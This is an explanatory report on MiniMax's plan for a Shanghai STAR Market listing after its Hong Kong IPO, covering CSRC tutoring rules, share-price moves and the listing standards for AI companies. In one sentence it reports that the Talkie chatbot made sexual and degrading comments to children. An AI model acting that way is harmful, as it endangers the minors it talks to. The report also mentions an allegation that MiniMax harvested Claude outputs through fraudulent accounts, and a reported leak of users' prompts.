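# MiniMax's plan to list on Shanghai's STAR Market after its Hong Kong IPO

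## MiniMax, its Hong Kong listing and the market it wants to join

MiniMax is a Shanghai company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) models, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 9 January 2026. On 29 May 2026 it signed an agreement with CITIC Securities, one of China's largest brokerages, to prepare for a second listing, on the mainland and in yuan. The agreement began tutoring, a period of examination and training that a company must complete before it can apply to list. CITIC's latest progress report covers the period to 13 October. According to *MiniMax更新IPO辅导备案进展* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), CITIC will next prepare the company for the inspection that ends tutoring. MiniMax, whose main announcement in early December 2026 was a new model, has not announced an application or an offering size and has sold no yuan shares.

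In a filing to the Hong Kong exchange on 31 May, MiniMax said it was targeting the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's market for technology companies, but its directors had approved only a preliminary proposal to explore a listing. Any concrete plan would need further approval from the directors, shareholders and regulators, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax explores STAR Market listing after Hong Kong debut*.

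### The company and its products

Sources differ on who founded MiniMax. Caproasia's *China AI Startup MiniMax Hong Kong IPO Share Price Increased +109%* (2026) lists Yan Junjie, Yang Bin and Zhou Yucong, but the company's draft prospectus, which is the better authority, calls Yan and Yun Yeyi "our founders". Zhou, now an executive director, joined from the electronics group Huawei in March 2022 to work on visual models, according to MiniMax's *Management Team* page. Yang is not on the current board.

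Yan is chairman and chief executive. He was born in 1989 and was previously a vice president of SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company, and chief technology officer of its smart city business, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Yun is an executive director.

Published founding dates for MiniMax range from November 2021 to early 2022, mostly because writers count from different events. The company's main Shanghai entity was registered in November 2021, according to DoNews' *四年亏近27亿美元，2000亿AI巨头回A却被“泼冷水”？* (2026), which took the date from the company database Tianyancha. *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* (Liu, 2025) gives December 2021. The draft prospectus gives 2022, and research work began that January. November 2021 is the firmest founding date because registration is a dated legal act, and January 2022 is the firmest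 date for the start of the company's work. Counting from any of these dates, MiniMax went public in a little over four years, which DoNews called a world record for an AI company.

MiniMax's first product was Glow, an app released in October 2022 that let people create virtual characters and chat with them. It had nearly 5 million users by February 2023 but disappeared from Chinese app stores that year. MiniMax brought the idea back as Talkie in foreign markets and Xingye in China. Hailuo AI followed in 2024 and became known for generating short videos from written descriptions. In March 2024, the internet group Alibaba led a US$600 million investment that valued MiniMax at US$2.5 billion. Other backers include Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, and the games studio miHoYo.

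Consumers pay for MiniMax's apps, which include Hailuo, Talkie, Xingye and a general assistant called MiniMax Agent. Businesses and developers pay to use the underlying models in their own software through its Open Platform. The apps brought in 67.2% of revenue in 2025, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), but in the first half of 2026 the platform and other business services supplied 63.4%.

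Text models drive much of that business. The company released M2 and M2.1 in the last quarter of 2025, along with M2-her, a version tuned for long conversations that runs inside Talkie and Xingye. M2.5 followed in February 2026 and M3 around the start of June. MiniMax announced its newest model, M4, in December. It has 2.74 trillion parameters, the numerical values learned in training, and uses 66 billion of them to process each token, or fragment of text. It can take in a million tokens at once.

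M4's design also reflects the shortage of advanced chips in China. As a model reads a long document, it has to store intermediate results, normally in expensive high-speed memory. M4 moves much of this data to ordinary solid-state drives and keeps only the frequently used part close to the processor (TechNode, *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support*, 2026). The model can run on Chinese processors, including Huawei's Ascend 950DT. MiniMax plans to publish the model's weights, or parameters, after safety evaluations that it hopes will take weeks.

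MiniMax counted more than 236 million users across over 200 countries and regions by the end of 2025, plus 214,000 business customers and developers. The user figure is cumulative, so it includes everyone who has ever used a product and does not measure how many still do. In its listing documents, MiniMax reported about 119,700 paying users in 2023, 650,300 in 2024 and 1,771,600 in the first nine months of 2025. The 2025 figure is less than 1% of the cumulative total.

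MiniMax earned 73.0% of its US$79 million revenue in 2025 outside mainland China, up from 69.8% in 2024. This share, which includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, fell to about 60% in the first half of 2026. Earning so much abroad or in those three markets is unusual for a company that wants to sell shares to mainland investors, and it exposes MiniMax to foreign courts and regulators.

Some of that exposure has already led to disputes. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued in the United States in September 2025, alleging that Hailuo AI copied their characters. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused MiniMax and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models to improve their own. In November 2026 the security firm Dragos said that MiniMax's cloud servers were leaking users' prompts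 and confidential information. Talkie went offline in the UK and Australia the same month, after reports that it had made sexual and degrading comments to children. CITIC's work during tutoring includes a full investigation of the company's affairs, which would ordinarily cover matters like these.

### The Hong Kong IPO of January 2026

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. MiniMax passed its hearing at the Hong Kong exchange on 17 December 2025, took applications for shares from 31 December to 6 January, and began trading on 9 January. It listed under Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, a route for specialist technology companies. Zhipu, a Beijing rival that also develops large models, had listed the day before.

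MiniMax offered its shares at between HK$151 and HK$165 and sold them at the top of that range. It set aside only 5% of the initial offer, 1,269,480 shares, for the Hong Kong public and the rest for international investors. Jiemian's *MiniMax IPO draws 1,209 times subscription in retail offering* reported that investors had borrowed HK$253.3 billion to apply for the public shares, which were worth about HK$209 million. The 1,209 in the headline is the ratio of those two figures. It overstates demand, because applicants who expect to receive a small fraction of what they ask for have reason to ask for far more than they want, and much of the money was borrowed for a few days.

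The shares closed their first day at HK$345, 109% above the issue price, which valued the company at about US$13.5 billion. MiniMax received only the issue price, and the first-day gain went to the investors who had been allotted shares.

Reports of how much MiniMax raised give two figures, HK$4.19 billion and US$619 million, but HK$4.19 billion was worth only about US$538 million. The share counts in MiniMax's official notice of the offer, published on the exchange's website, explain the gap. The company could enlarge the sale in two ways. An "offer size adjustment option" allowed up to 3,808,380 extra shares if demand was strong, and it lapsed before trading began. An over-allotment option, which lets underwriters call for more shares after an IPO to cover any they have sold beyond the planned number, ran from the first day of trading until early February.

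| Shares sold | Number | At HK$165 each | In US dollars (at HK$7.78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic offer | 25,389,220 | HK$4.19 billion | US$538 million |
| With the offer size adjustment option | 29,197,600 | HK$4.82 billion | US$619 million |
| With the over-allotment option as well, in full | 33,577,240 | HK$5.54 billion | US$712 million |

The lower figure is therefore the basic offer and the higher one the enlarged offer. Over-allotment usually explains a gap like this, and the arithmetic alone cannot rule it out, because if the offer had not been enlarged, the over-allotment option would have covered exactly the same number of extra shares. The timing does rule it out, because Caproasia was already reporting US$619 million on 9 January, the first day the underwriters could have used the option. The best figure for the IPO is thus HK$4.82 billion before expenses, with any over-allotment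 on top. In return, MiniMax gave up a little under a tenth of the company.

### How Hong Kong differs from the mainland

Hong Kong is part of China but has its own currency, financial regulators and stock exchange. Investors bought MiniMax's shares there with Hong Kong dollars, which convert freely into other currencies and keep a nearly fixed rate against the US dollar. A mainland listing would raise yuan (also called renminbi), and China controls how much of it crosses the border. MiniMax has its headquarters in Shanghai but most of its customers abroad, so the two currencies are not fully interchangeable for the company.

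The two markets also have different investors. Hong Kong is open to investors from around the world, although each offering has its own limits. MiniMax reserved the public portion of its IPO for people in Hong Kong, and in the United States it could sell only to large institutions. Mainland exchanges mainly serve domestic investors, including pension funds, industrial funds and a very large number of individuals. But a trading link called Stock Connect lets investors on each side buy selected shares on the other, and licensed foreign institutions can buy on the mainland directly. As Zhang points out in *AI firm MiniMax prepares mainland China listing after shares surge Hong Kong*, a Shanghai listing would give mainland investors a direct way to invest in an AI developer, where until now their choice has largely been chipmakers.

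Three terms for shares recur in coverage of the plan:

- An **A share** is a share priced in yuan and traded on a mainland Chinese exchange.
- An **H share** is a share traded in Hong Kong and issued by a company incorporated in mainland China.
- **A+H** is the press's name for being listed in both places.

MiniMax's registered office is in the Cayman Islands, so the shares it sold in January are not H shares in the strict sense, though Chinese newspapers still call its plan A+H. The *Trading Arrangement Notices* from HKEX, the company that runs the Hong Kong exchange, describe the stock as "Class A Ordinary shares", but MiniMax has no A shares. The "A" here distinguishes the stock from a second class of MiniMax shares with different voting rights.

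The approval process also differs. In Hong Kong, a company applies to the exchange and must pass a hearing before its listing committee, as MiniMax did in December 2025. On the mainland, the exchange reviews the application, but the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national markets regulator, must also register the offering. The CSRC is involved well before registration because its local bureaus supervise tutoring. MiniMax signed its tutoring agreement and filed it with the Shanghai bureau on the same day.

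Both systems also require a sponsor, a financial firm that investigates the company, prepares it for listing and answers to regulators for the quality of the application. The same firm often also underwrites the listing, which means finding buyers for the shares. MiniMax had several joint sponsors in Hong Kong. In Shanghai, the firm that tutors a company normally goes on to sponsor it, which would make CITIC the sponsor if MiniMax applies.

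The STAR Market opened in 2019 to help Chinese technology companies raise money at home, and it admits some that, like MiniMax, have never made a profit. On 28 May, the day before MiniMax signed with CITIC, a reporter asked Yan when the company would become profitable. Yan answered that the industry's core issue was still "how to accelerate development", according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

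Yicai's *MiniMax Plunges as Chinese ‘AI Tiger’ Readies Secondary Listing in Shanghai* gave a higher valuation, more flexible financing and a better-known brand as the aims of a second listing within five months of the first. In the Shanghai Securities News (上海证券报) report *科创板第五套标准扩围至大模型企业，智谱、MiniMax“回A”有望提速*, investment bankers argued that Hong Kong gives a model developer access to international money, while the mainland adds long-term domestic investors such as the national social security fund. They also argued that mainland investors value good AI companies more highly. Bankers earn fees from listings and can be expected to favour them, but their argument about access is sound because the two markets draw on largely separate pools of savings. Their claim about higher valuations is a forecast that can't be tested for MiniMax until the company sets a price in yuan.

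## The filing of 29 May 2026 and the tutoring since

CITIC Securities signed the tutoring agreement with MiniMax on Friday 29 May 2026 and applied to register the tutoring the same day, and the CSRC's Shanghai bureau accepted the application at once, according to Eastmoney (东方财富网). The CSRC disclosed the agreement on Saturday, China Daily reported. MiniMax told Hong Kong investors on the evening of Sunday 31 May.

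*大模型MiniMax更新A股上市进展，为辅导验收做准备* (2026), a report in the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报), dates the registration to 30 May instead, which may be the day the bureau published its record. The difference hardly matters, because the date only determines when the minimum tutoring period began.

The Shanghai exchange was receptive to large technology listings. A week earlier it had approved the memory chipmaker ChangXin's 29.5 billion yuan (US$4.4 billion) share sale, and it planned to review the robot maker Unitree's application on 1 June, Zhang reported. Caixin's *MiniMax Eyes Shanghai Listing as China AI Firms Chase Capital* (2026) attributed MiniMax's move largely to rising computing costs and persistent losses.

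### What the announcement commits MiniMax to

MiniMax's Sunday announcement was titled *擬發行人民幣股份的初步建議* (2026), or "preliminary proposal for a possible issue of yuan shares". The directors had approved only exploring the proposal, which might involve signing agreements with professional advisers and consulting regulators. MiniMax had already hired advisers on whether it met the STAR Market's conditions and had signed the tutoring agreement. The announcement did not name CITIC, whose role became public through the CSRC's website.

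MiniMax gave no number of shares, price, fundraising target or timetable. A concrete plan would be subject to any further votes by directors and shareholders, and to any clearance required from the CSRC, the Hong Kong and Shanghai exchanges, and the mainland share registry. MiniMax warned that the proposal might change and that the sale might not happen.

Some of the press made the plan sound firmer than this. DoNews described MiniMax as sounding the bugle for a mainland listing. Wang and Woo, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the company was "exploring" one, which is closer to the Chinese text. MiniMax's directors have not announced a vote for a STAR Market listing, whereas Zhipu's directors voted on 1 June for one that would raise up to 15 billion yuan.

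MiniMax's only undertaking in the announcement was to publish further notices of any material progress, as Hong Kong's rules require. It issued the announcement under the provisions on inside information, which oblige a listed company to disclose unpublished facts that are likely to move its share price. If the directors approved an offering size, shareholders should learn of it promptly. No such notice had appeared by early December, which suggests that the directors had not approved a size, though they may well have discussed one.

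The terms of the tutoring agreement are not public. Agreements of this kind can cover the staff involved, the people to be taught, the timetable, the fees, and what happens if either side breaks the contract or ends it early. If the agreement ends during tutoring, CITIC has five working days to withdraw the registration. The tutoring rules do not oblige MiniMax to apply for a listing, so it could abandon the plan with few consequences beyond CITIC's fees and some embarrassment.

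### How tutoring works

The CSRC (中国证监会) set out the procedure for pre-IPO tutoring in its rules, *首次公开发行股票并上市辅导监管规定*. Tutoring is meant to give a company the governance, accounting and internal controls that a listed company needs, and to help the people in charge understand their legal duties. Local bureaus had previously supervised tutoring according to their own practices, and the CSRC explained in its drafting note, *《首次公开发行股票并上市辅导监管规定》立法说明*, that it wanted a uniform system.

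The CSRC reissued the rules on 15 March 2024, effective immediately, through *中国证券监督管理委员会公告〔2024〕2号* (2024). Huabao Securities analysts 卫, 廖 and 陈 (2024), in *全链条从严监管，旨在提升投资者获得感*, describe the revision as part of a package of measures to tighten supervision and improve the quality of listed companies. The steps and time limits below come from the original rules, and the revision may have changed some of them.

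A sponsor conducts the tutoring and must assign at least two sponsor representatives, who are personally responsible for the quality of a listing application. The company's lawyers and accountants must cooperate. MiniMax's are Commerce & Finance (通商) and EY (安永), respectively.

The CSRC bureau for the area where a company is located supervises its tutoring. If the company is located abroad, the supervisor is the bureau for its main place of business in China or for its domestic securities office. A Cayman company with its headquarters in Shanghai therefore reports to the Shanghai bureau.

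To register, the sponsor submits the agreement, proof that it has approved the project internally, and its staff's qualifications. It also lists the people it must teach: the company's directors, senior executives, controlling shareholders and every shareholder with at least 5%. If one of these shareholders is a company or fund, the sponsor must teach the person who legally represents or manages it.

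The classes cover securities law, the proper running of a listed company, disclosure, and the duty to keep promises made to investors. The company must also learn what kind of business each mainland market is meant for, so that it applies to the right one. The bureau can set a test on these subjects, but anyone already qualified as an independent director or board secretary may ask to skip it.

Besides teaching, the sponsor examines how the company makes decisions, keeps its accounts and enforces its internal controls, and presses it to correct any faults. The sponsor reports to the bureau every quarter. If it misses the deadline more than twice, the bureau treats the registration as withdrawn.

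| Stage | Time limit in the original rules | MiniMax's position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The sponsor files within 5 working days of signing, and the bureau has 5 more once the papers are complete | Complete: CITIC filed on the day of signing |
| Tutoring | At least 3 months, in principle | Just over 6 months |
| Progress reports | Within 15 days of the end of each quarter | Latest report published on 15 October |
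| Acceptance inspection | 20 working days, not counting time for corrections | No start announced |
| Application to list | Within 12 months of the bureau's completion letter | No application announced |

Before the acceptance inspection, the project must pass the sponsor's internal review. The sponsor then gives the bureau a file that includes a report on the problems found and how far the company has fixed them, audited accounts for three years and the latest part-year, the sponsor's working papers, and a prospectus that its reviewers have approved. MiniMax must therefore make most of the decisions about the offering and nearly finish the prospectus before the inspection can begin.

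Bureau officials read the file, visit the company and interview its executives and main technical staff. They check whether the sponsor carried out its plan, whether it got the company to put its governance, accounts and controls in order, and whether the company's leaders understand their duties. If the sponsor's work falls short, the bureau can ask for corrections once, and it ends the inspection if the sponsor can't complete them within six months.

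A successful inspection ends with a completion letter, but the bureau can pass any remaining concerns to the officials who review the listing application. If the letter expires before the company applies, the company must repeat the tutoring and inspection. If it decides to list on a different mainland market in the meantime, it needs a new inspection and some more tutoring, but the tutoring need not last another three months.

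The letter would give little indication of whether MiniMax qualifies for the STAR Market. Under the CSRC's rules, inspectors assess how well the sponsor has done the tutoring and make no substantive judgment on whether the company meets the listing conditions. The Shanghai exchange would decide separately whether MiniMax can use the fifth listing standard, the route for companies without profits or much revenue.

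### CITIC's two progress reports

CITIC published its second report on 15 October, the deadline for the third quarter. It covers 10 July to 13 October, so the first report, which was due by 15 July, should cover the end of May to about 9 July. The accounts of the second report in Eastmoney and Southern Metropolis Daily include nothing from the first, which makes it hard to judge how much MiniMax's governance improved over the summer.

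In the October report, CITIC stated that it had completed full due diligence, taught group classes and kept in regular contact with the other advisers. It said it had also pressed MiniMax to set clear business goals and draw up a plan for investing the proceeds. This plan is the clearest sign yet of a concrete offering, since a company needs some idea of how much it will raise before it can divide up the money. Neither newspaper reports an amount or says that the directors have approved the plan.

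CITIC found that MiniMax had set up its governance structure and management policies but could implement them better. CITIC worded this mildly and identified no particular fault, so the finding is weak evidence of a serious problem. It said it would use the results of its investigation to keep reviewing MiniMax's governance, recommend corrections and press the company to follow its internal controls strictly. CITIC has to make progress on this before the bureau's inspection, because the inspection will cover the same subjects.

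CITIC's next task is to prepare for the acceptance inspection, so Eastmoney concluded that tutoring had entered its second half. That is reasonable given the order of the work, but CITIC gave no date for the inspection and tutoring has no fixed maximum length, so the halfway point is unknown.

CITIC has also had more to investigate since October. In November, after the period the report covers, Dragos made its claim about MiniMax's servers and Talkie was withdrawn from two countries. Both events raise questions about the company's internal controls.

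The third report isn't due until 15 January 2027, so its absence in early December doesn't indicate a delay. MiniMax has not announced a change of status either. Even if CITIC had submitted a complete file in the second week of December, the bureau's 20 working days would have run into January. MiniMax is nonetheless well behind Zhipu, which reached the inspection stage on 17 June. Six days later, *智谱六个月内市值突破万亿港元，同期MiniMax股价腰斩* (2026), from the business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), described MiniMax as still at the registration stage.

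### Why the shares fell on 1 and 2 June

MiniMax's shares closed at HK$840 on Friday 29 May, which valued the company at HK$264 billion. On Monday 1 June, the first trading day after the announcement, they closed at HK$708, down 15.7%. They fell another 5.7% on Tuesday, to about HK$667. MiniMax lost about a fifth of its market value in two days, roughly HK$55 billion, though its shares were still worth four times their IPO price.

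Yicai connected Monday's fall with the listing plan, and DoNews wrote that investors did not seem enthusiastic about it. Investors could reasonably dislike such a plan because selling new shares reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company, and seeking more money within five months of an IPO can suggest that a company is spending it quickly. But MiniMax had not said how many shares it might sell, so investors could not calculate how much the sale would dilute their holdings.

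The timing also counts against this explanation. Investors could read about the agreement on Saturday and the company's announcement on Sunday, yet the shares opened about 7% higher on Monday, according to *智谱万亿，该重估MiniMax了*, an article from the investment news site PEdaily (投资界). The shares then fell 21% from that opening price of roughly HK$899 by the close. If the listing plan had alarmed investors, the shares should have opened lower.

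MiniMax released M3 on the same Monday, and PEdaily blamed the way the company charged for the model. MiniMax had changed the billing rules of its Token Plan without warning at the time of the release, and users found their usage allowances had shrunk sharply. Their complaints crowded out discussion of M3's abilities, although it had scored 59.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Caixin reported that M3 was also more expensive than models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

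MiniMax halved M3's price about a week after the increase, according to Huxiu. That supports the idea that its pricing had gone wrong, though competition alone could have forced the cut. PEdaily was arguing that the market undervalued MiniMax, and a billing mistake suits that argument because a company can fix one quickly. Even so, PEdaily's account fits Monday's rise and fall better than the listing plan does.

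The fall was probably larger because few shares were available to trade. Most holders were still under lock-up, and Huxiu put the tradable portion at less than 10% of the company. With so few shares available, a modest amount of buying or selling can move the price a long way, so the 7% rise at the opening is weaker evidence of what investors thought than it would be for a widely traded stock.

Two other facts make the listing plan less convincing as the main cause. MiniMax was due to join the Hang Seng Tech Index after the close on 5 June, as Yicai noted, so funds that track the index would soon have to buy its shares. Zhipu had also been preparing for a STAR Market listing since late April, and its shares rose to a record on 22 June. Investors were evidently willing to pay more for an AI developer seeking a second listing, at least when they liked its products.

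The dispute over M3's billing is therefore the more likely main cause of Monday's fall. Some shareholders may still have sold because they feared dilution, and daily prices cannot distinguish their sales from those of investors disappointed with M3. Either explanation fits Tuesday's smaller fall.

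## Listing without profits: the STAR Market's entry standards

Once MiniMax finishes tutoring, it must still meet the Shanghai exchange's conditions for joining the STAR Market. Some apply to all applicants, including three years of continuous operation and clean audit reports on the accounts and internal controls. An applicant must also meet at least one of five financial standards, and only the first requires a profit. The table is based on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Offering Requirements*, a summary for applicants.

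| Standard | Minimum market value | Minimum revenue in the latest year | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (two options) | 1 billion yuan | None | A profit in each of the last two years, totalling at least 50 million yuan |
| | 1 billion yuan | 100 million yuan | A profit in the latest year |
| Second | 1.5 billion yuan | 200 million yuan | Research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years |
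| Third | 2 billion yuan | 300 million yuan | Net cash from operations of at least 100 million yuan over three years |
| Fourth | 3 billion yuan | 300 million yuan | None |
| Fifth | 4 billion yuan | None | A large market, any state approvals the business needs, early results and, outside medicine, a clear technical advantage |

Market value here means the value expected at listing. The minimum rises as the accounting tests become easier, so a high valuation can make up for a lack of earnings. Companies registered abroad, including MiniMax, have separate rules, but press coverage of its plan has focused on the fifth standard. Comparing MiniMax's accounts with all five standards shows how much it needs the fifth.

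### MiniMax's revenue against each standard

MiniMax's 2025 revenue was US$79.04 million. *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* (Shen, 2026) converts 4 billion yuan to US$591 million, or about 6.77 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, MiniMax's revenue was about 535 million yuan. A prospectus might use a different rate, but the revenue would stay above 300 million yuan unless the rate were below 3.80 yuan to the dollar.

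Market value is no obstacle either. Even at its Hong Kong issue price, the company was worth about 44 billion yuan, 11 times the highest minimum in the table.

MiniMax fails the first standard because it lost about US$1.87 billion in 2025. It has enough revenue for the third, but that standard also requires 100 million yuan of cash from operations, which MiniMax is very unlikely to have generated because it has made losses every year.

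MiniMax meets the second standard's revenue test and almost certainly its research test, which requires research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years. Its revenue for 2024 and 2025 together was about US$110 million, and 15% of that is roughly US$16 million, a small research budget for a company that trains its own large models. Including 2023 revenue would raise the requirement only slightly.

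The fourth standard is the simplest for a company like MiniMax, which meets both of its requirements: revenue of 300 million yuan and a market value of 3 billion yuan. A mainland company with the same accounts could therefore apply without a profit and without using the fifth standard.

Most loss-making companies on the STAR Market have listed under standards other than the fifth. By July 2026 the market had admitted 63 companies that were unprofitable when they listed, but only 24 had used the fifth standard (China Securities Journal, 2026). Recent applications show the same pattern. *上半年IPO申报放量升温 科创赛道扩容与从严审核并行* (Yang, 2026) reports that the exchange accepted 49 applications in the first half of 2026. Of these, 24 came from unprofitable companies, and seven used the fifth standard.

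The CSRC also tests whether a company is innovative enough for the STAR Market. Its April 2024 draft revision of the test included a requirement for either 300 million yuan of revenue in the latest year or average growth of 25% a year over three years. The draft exempted companies using the fifth standard from this requirement, but MiniMax would not need the exemption.

### How a route for drug developers came to cover AI

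The fifth standard dates from the STAR Market's creation in 2019 and particularly suits drug development. A new medicine can take years to earn anything, but official permission for each stage of clinical trials gives outsiders some evidence of progress. To use the standard, a drug company needs permission to begin phase II trials of at least one main product. These trials test whether a treatment works in patients. All 20 companies that had listed under the standard by mid-2025 were drug developers, according to the 21st Century Business Herald's *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型 “梁文锋们”要来了* (2026).

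By then, no company had listed under the standard for about two years. The last was Genrix in June 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai's Star Market to Launch 'Growth Tier' to Back Tech Startups* (2025). The CSRC said in March 2025 that it would cautiously resume use of the standard. On 18 June 2025 it extended the standard to AI, commercial spaceflight and the "low-altitude economy", a Chinese policy term for businesses such as drones.

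AI companies were eligible in principle a year before the rule that the press has linked to MiniMax, but the exchange had not yet written detailed criteria for them. It wrote criteria for rocket makers first, in December 2025, and for AI companies in June 2026.

CSRC chairman Wu Qing announced the extension to large-model companies on 17 June 2026 at the Lujiazui Forum, an annual finance conference in Shanghai. Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026) reported that Wu promised to "actively support" good large-model companies in going public. The exchange published its criteria the same day.

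The criteria for large models were final, but a rule change to support fields such as quantum technology, robotics and brain-computer interfaces was still a draft, as the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Solicits Public Comments on the Interim Provisions* (2026) shows. Shen had reported it as an amendment made that day.

Yang found that all seven companies that applied under the fifth standard in the first half of 2026 were in biomedicine or medical engineering, and none was a model developer. But the half-year ended only 13 days after the rule appeared, so the count gives little idea of eventual demand.

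### The growth tier and who may buy its shares

When the CSRC revived the fifth standard in June 2025, it also created a "science and technology innovation growth tier" within the STAR Market for companies that are unprofitable when they list. The tier has no entry test of its own. Existing companies that had not made a profit since listing joined when the rules took effect in July 2025. Newly listed unprofitable companies join on their first day of trading, whichever listing standard they used, so MiniMax would be in the tier even if it listed under a different standard from the fifth.

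The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Answers Reporter’s Questions on the Release and Implementation* (2025) explains that a "U" after a share's short name marks the company as unprofitable, and that a further mark on trading screens distinguishes new members of the tier from old ones.

To buy shares in loss-making companies, individuals need at least 500,000 yuan (about US$74,000) in assets and two years of investment experience, the same as for other STAR Market companies. Before buying shares in a newly listed company in the tier, ordinary investors must also sign a statement covering its particular risks, including continued losses and failed research. The companies must describe these risks in their annual reports and other announcements.

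A company that was already listed leaves the tier after its first profit since listing. To leave, a new one must meet the first listing standard, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *《上海证券交易所科创板上市公司自律监管指引第5号——科创成长层》起草说明*, the drafting note to the tier's rules. The exchange says this stricter condition is meant to push new companies to develop faster. It would add very little for MiniMax, whose revenue already exceeds 100 million yuan a year. A single profitable year would satisfy the standard's second option as long as the company's market value stayed above 1 billion yuan.

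The first new members began trading on 28 October 2025. Xinhua reported that the three companies came from biomedicine and semiconductors.

Two other reforms from the same package could affect MiniMax. One is "pre-review", in which the exchange examines an application confidentially before the company formally submits it. It is for companies that work on important technologies and that early disclosure of their plans or technical information could seriously harm. If the company then applies, it must publish the exchange's questions and its own answers, except for any secrets the exchange lets it withhold.

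Pre-review lets a company get further along in the listing process than the public record suggests. MiniMax can't be using it yet, because an applicant must first pass the inspection that ends tutoring. It would also struggle to show that it needed to keep its listing plans secret, because it announced them in May.

The other reform lets a company applying under the fifth standard name "senior professional institutional investors" among its shareholders as evidence of market confidence. Such an investor must have held at least 3% of the company, or invested more than 500 million yuan in it, for the two years before the application. It must also have backed at least five companies now on the STAR Market, or more than ten on major exchanges, in the past five years. Alibaba led a MiniMax funding round in March 2024, so it has held shares for long enough, but it would also have to meet the other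 conditions.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange said in 2025 that it would treat the presence of such investors only as a reference and that a company without them could still apply. Its *《上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号——人工智能大模型企业适用科创板第五套上市标准》起草说明*, the note explaining its June 2026 criteria for AI companies, gives them more weight, calling their investment an important consideration. The criteria themselves only require a company to disclose whether it has any such investors.

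### What Guideline No. 10 requires

The Shanghai Stock Exchange sets out its criteria for model developers in *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号*, or Guideline No. 10. An applicant's main business must be "the independent R&D of AI large models, model services, or model applications", in the English wording of the exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026). The requirement covers general-purpose models like MiniMax's and models built for a single industry.

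An applicant must have a clear technical advantage and major research results, or lead a national AI project. The guideline lists evidence the applicant should offer, such as the size, abilities, safety and reliability of its models, its access to data, and any breakthroughs in agents or in models that handle several kinds of media. The applicant must also report how its models ranked in leading Chinese and foreign evaluations over the past year. MiniMax has some recent results to report, including M3's narrow lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro. But rankings change quickly, and a result from June 2026 will count for less if the company applies well into 2027.

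When the company applies, it must have "launched" at least one large-model product that has "achieved large-scale application". The guideline sets no number for "large-scale". Companies can cite their users or installed devices at the end of the accounting period, recent use of their models, download rankings in AI communities, and examples of business use. There must also have been no serious technical setback since the launch.

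MiniMax should pass this test comfortably on its business customers and developers alone. Its much larger user total is cumulative, so the exchange would learn more from the number of active users or tokens processed.

The equivalent test for rocket makers is much easier to check. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第9号* requires a company to have put a payload into orbit on a medium or large rocket that uses reusable technology. Caixin called those rules stringent. For AI companies, the exchange has to judge whether a model's use is large-scale, which gives them more room to argue their case and makes the outcome harder to predict.

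The requirement for state approval also comes from the standard's origins in medicine. A model developer must obtain the approvals the law requires to offer its models to the public and sell them, and complete the related assessments and registrations. The guideline makes compliance with existing rules a condition of listing but creates no new licence, so an unregistered product could delay an application even if it earned very little.

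The company must also have a large market, with clear target customers and strong actual or potential demand. It should rank near the top of its industry and have a definite plan for making money from its models. The exchange can refuse a company whose commercial prospects look so poor that they threaten its survival. No rule sets a deadline for the company to become profitable, though it would have to give a fuller answer in a prospectus than Yan gave in May.

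MiniMax may find the guideline's article on legal compliance the hardest to meet. The article covers data security, privacy, intellectual property and fair competition, and it also requires companies with foreign business to follow China's rules on exporting technology and moving data across borders. The Hollywood studios' lawsuit is about intellectual property, and Dragos's report of leaking prompts is about data security. The rules on foreign business apply to most of what MiniMax sells.

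The guideline does not exclude a company for facing an unresolved lawsuit or an allegation, since neither proves that the company broke the law. But the sponsor must investigate compliance and give a definite opinion on it. As sponsor, CITIC would have to state that these disputes do not disqualify MiniMax.

### Did the June rule open the door for MiniMax?

The day after its release, the Shanghai Securities News (上海证券报) reported that the guideline had given MiniMax and Zhipu more certainty and that they were likely to benefit first. The 21st Century Business Herald went further, citing both companies' rising revenue and heavy losses as proof that the reasoning behind the reform was sound and calling the fifth standard a perfect fit for such businesses.

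MiniMax's and Zhipu's revenues do not support the stronger claim. The exchange's stated purpose was to help good model developers that have not yet reached "a certain scale of revenue", as Shen translated it. The exchange did not specify a figure, but 300 million yuan is the natural benchmark because a company above that level can use the fourth standard if it is valuable enough. In 2025, MiniMax had revenue of about 535 million yuan and Zhipu had 724 million.

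The guideline does not prevent a company with higher revenue from choosing the fifth standard, but the company would have more to prove. The exchange would still ask a company using the fourth standard about its technology and legal disputes, but that company would not need to satisfy each article of Guideline No. 10.

MiniMax also signed its tutoring agreement 19 days before the guideline appeared, so it was willing to start without the new criteria. This is weaker evidence than the revenue figures, because AI had been an eligible field since 2025 and MiniMax's advisers may well have expected detailed rules.

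The newspaper's more modest claim is reasonable. The CSRC has to register any offering, and its chairman has publicly backed listings by model developers, which the exchange has said it will "actively and prudently promote". After these statements, a company with large losses can expect a better reception, whichever standard it uses. The financial threshold matters more to smaller developers. The Shanghai Securities News named StepFun, Baichuan and ModelBest among the possible beneficiaries, and any of them with no profit and less than 200 million yuan of revenue would need the fifth standard.

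### Should such companies be allowed to list?

The exchange argues that model developers should be admitted because they have to pay for computing power and specialist staff long before they can expect a profit. Investment bankers quoted in the Shanghai Securities News argued that a profit requirement would force these companies either to give up frontier research for short-term earnings or to do without mainland capital.

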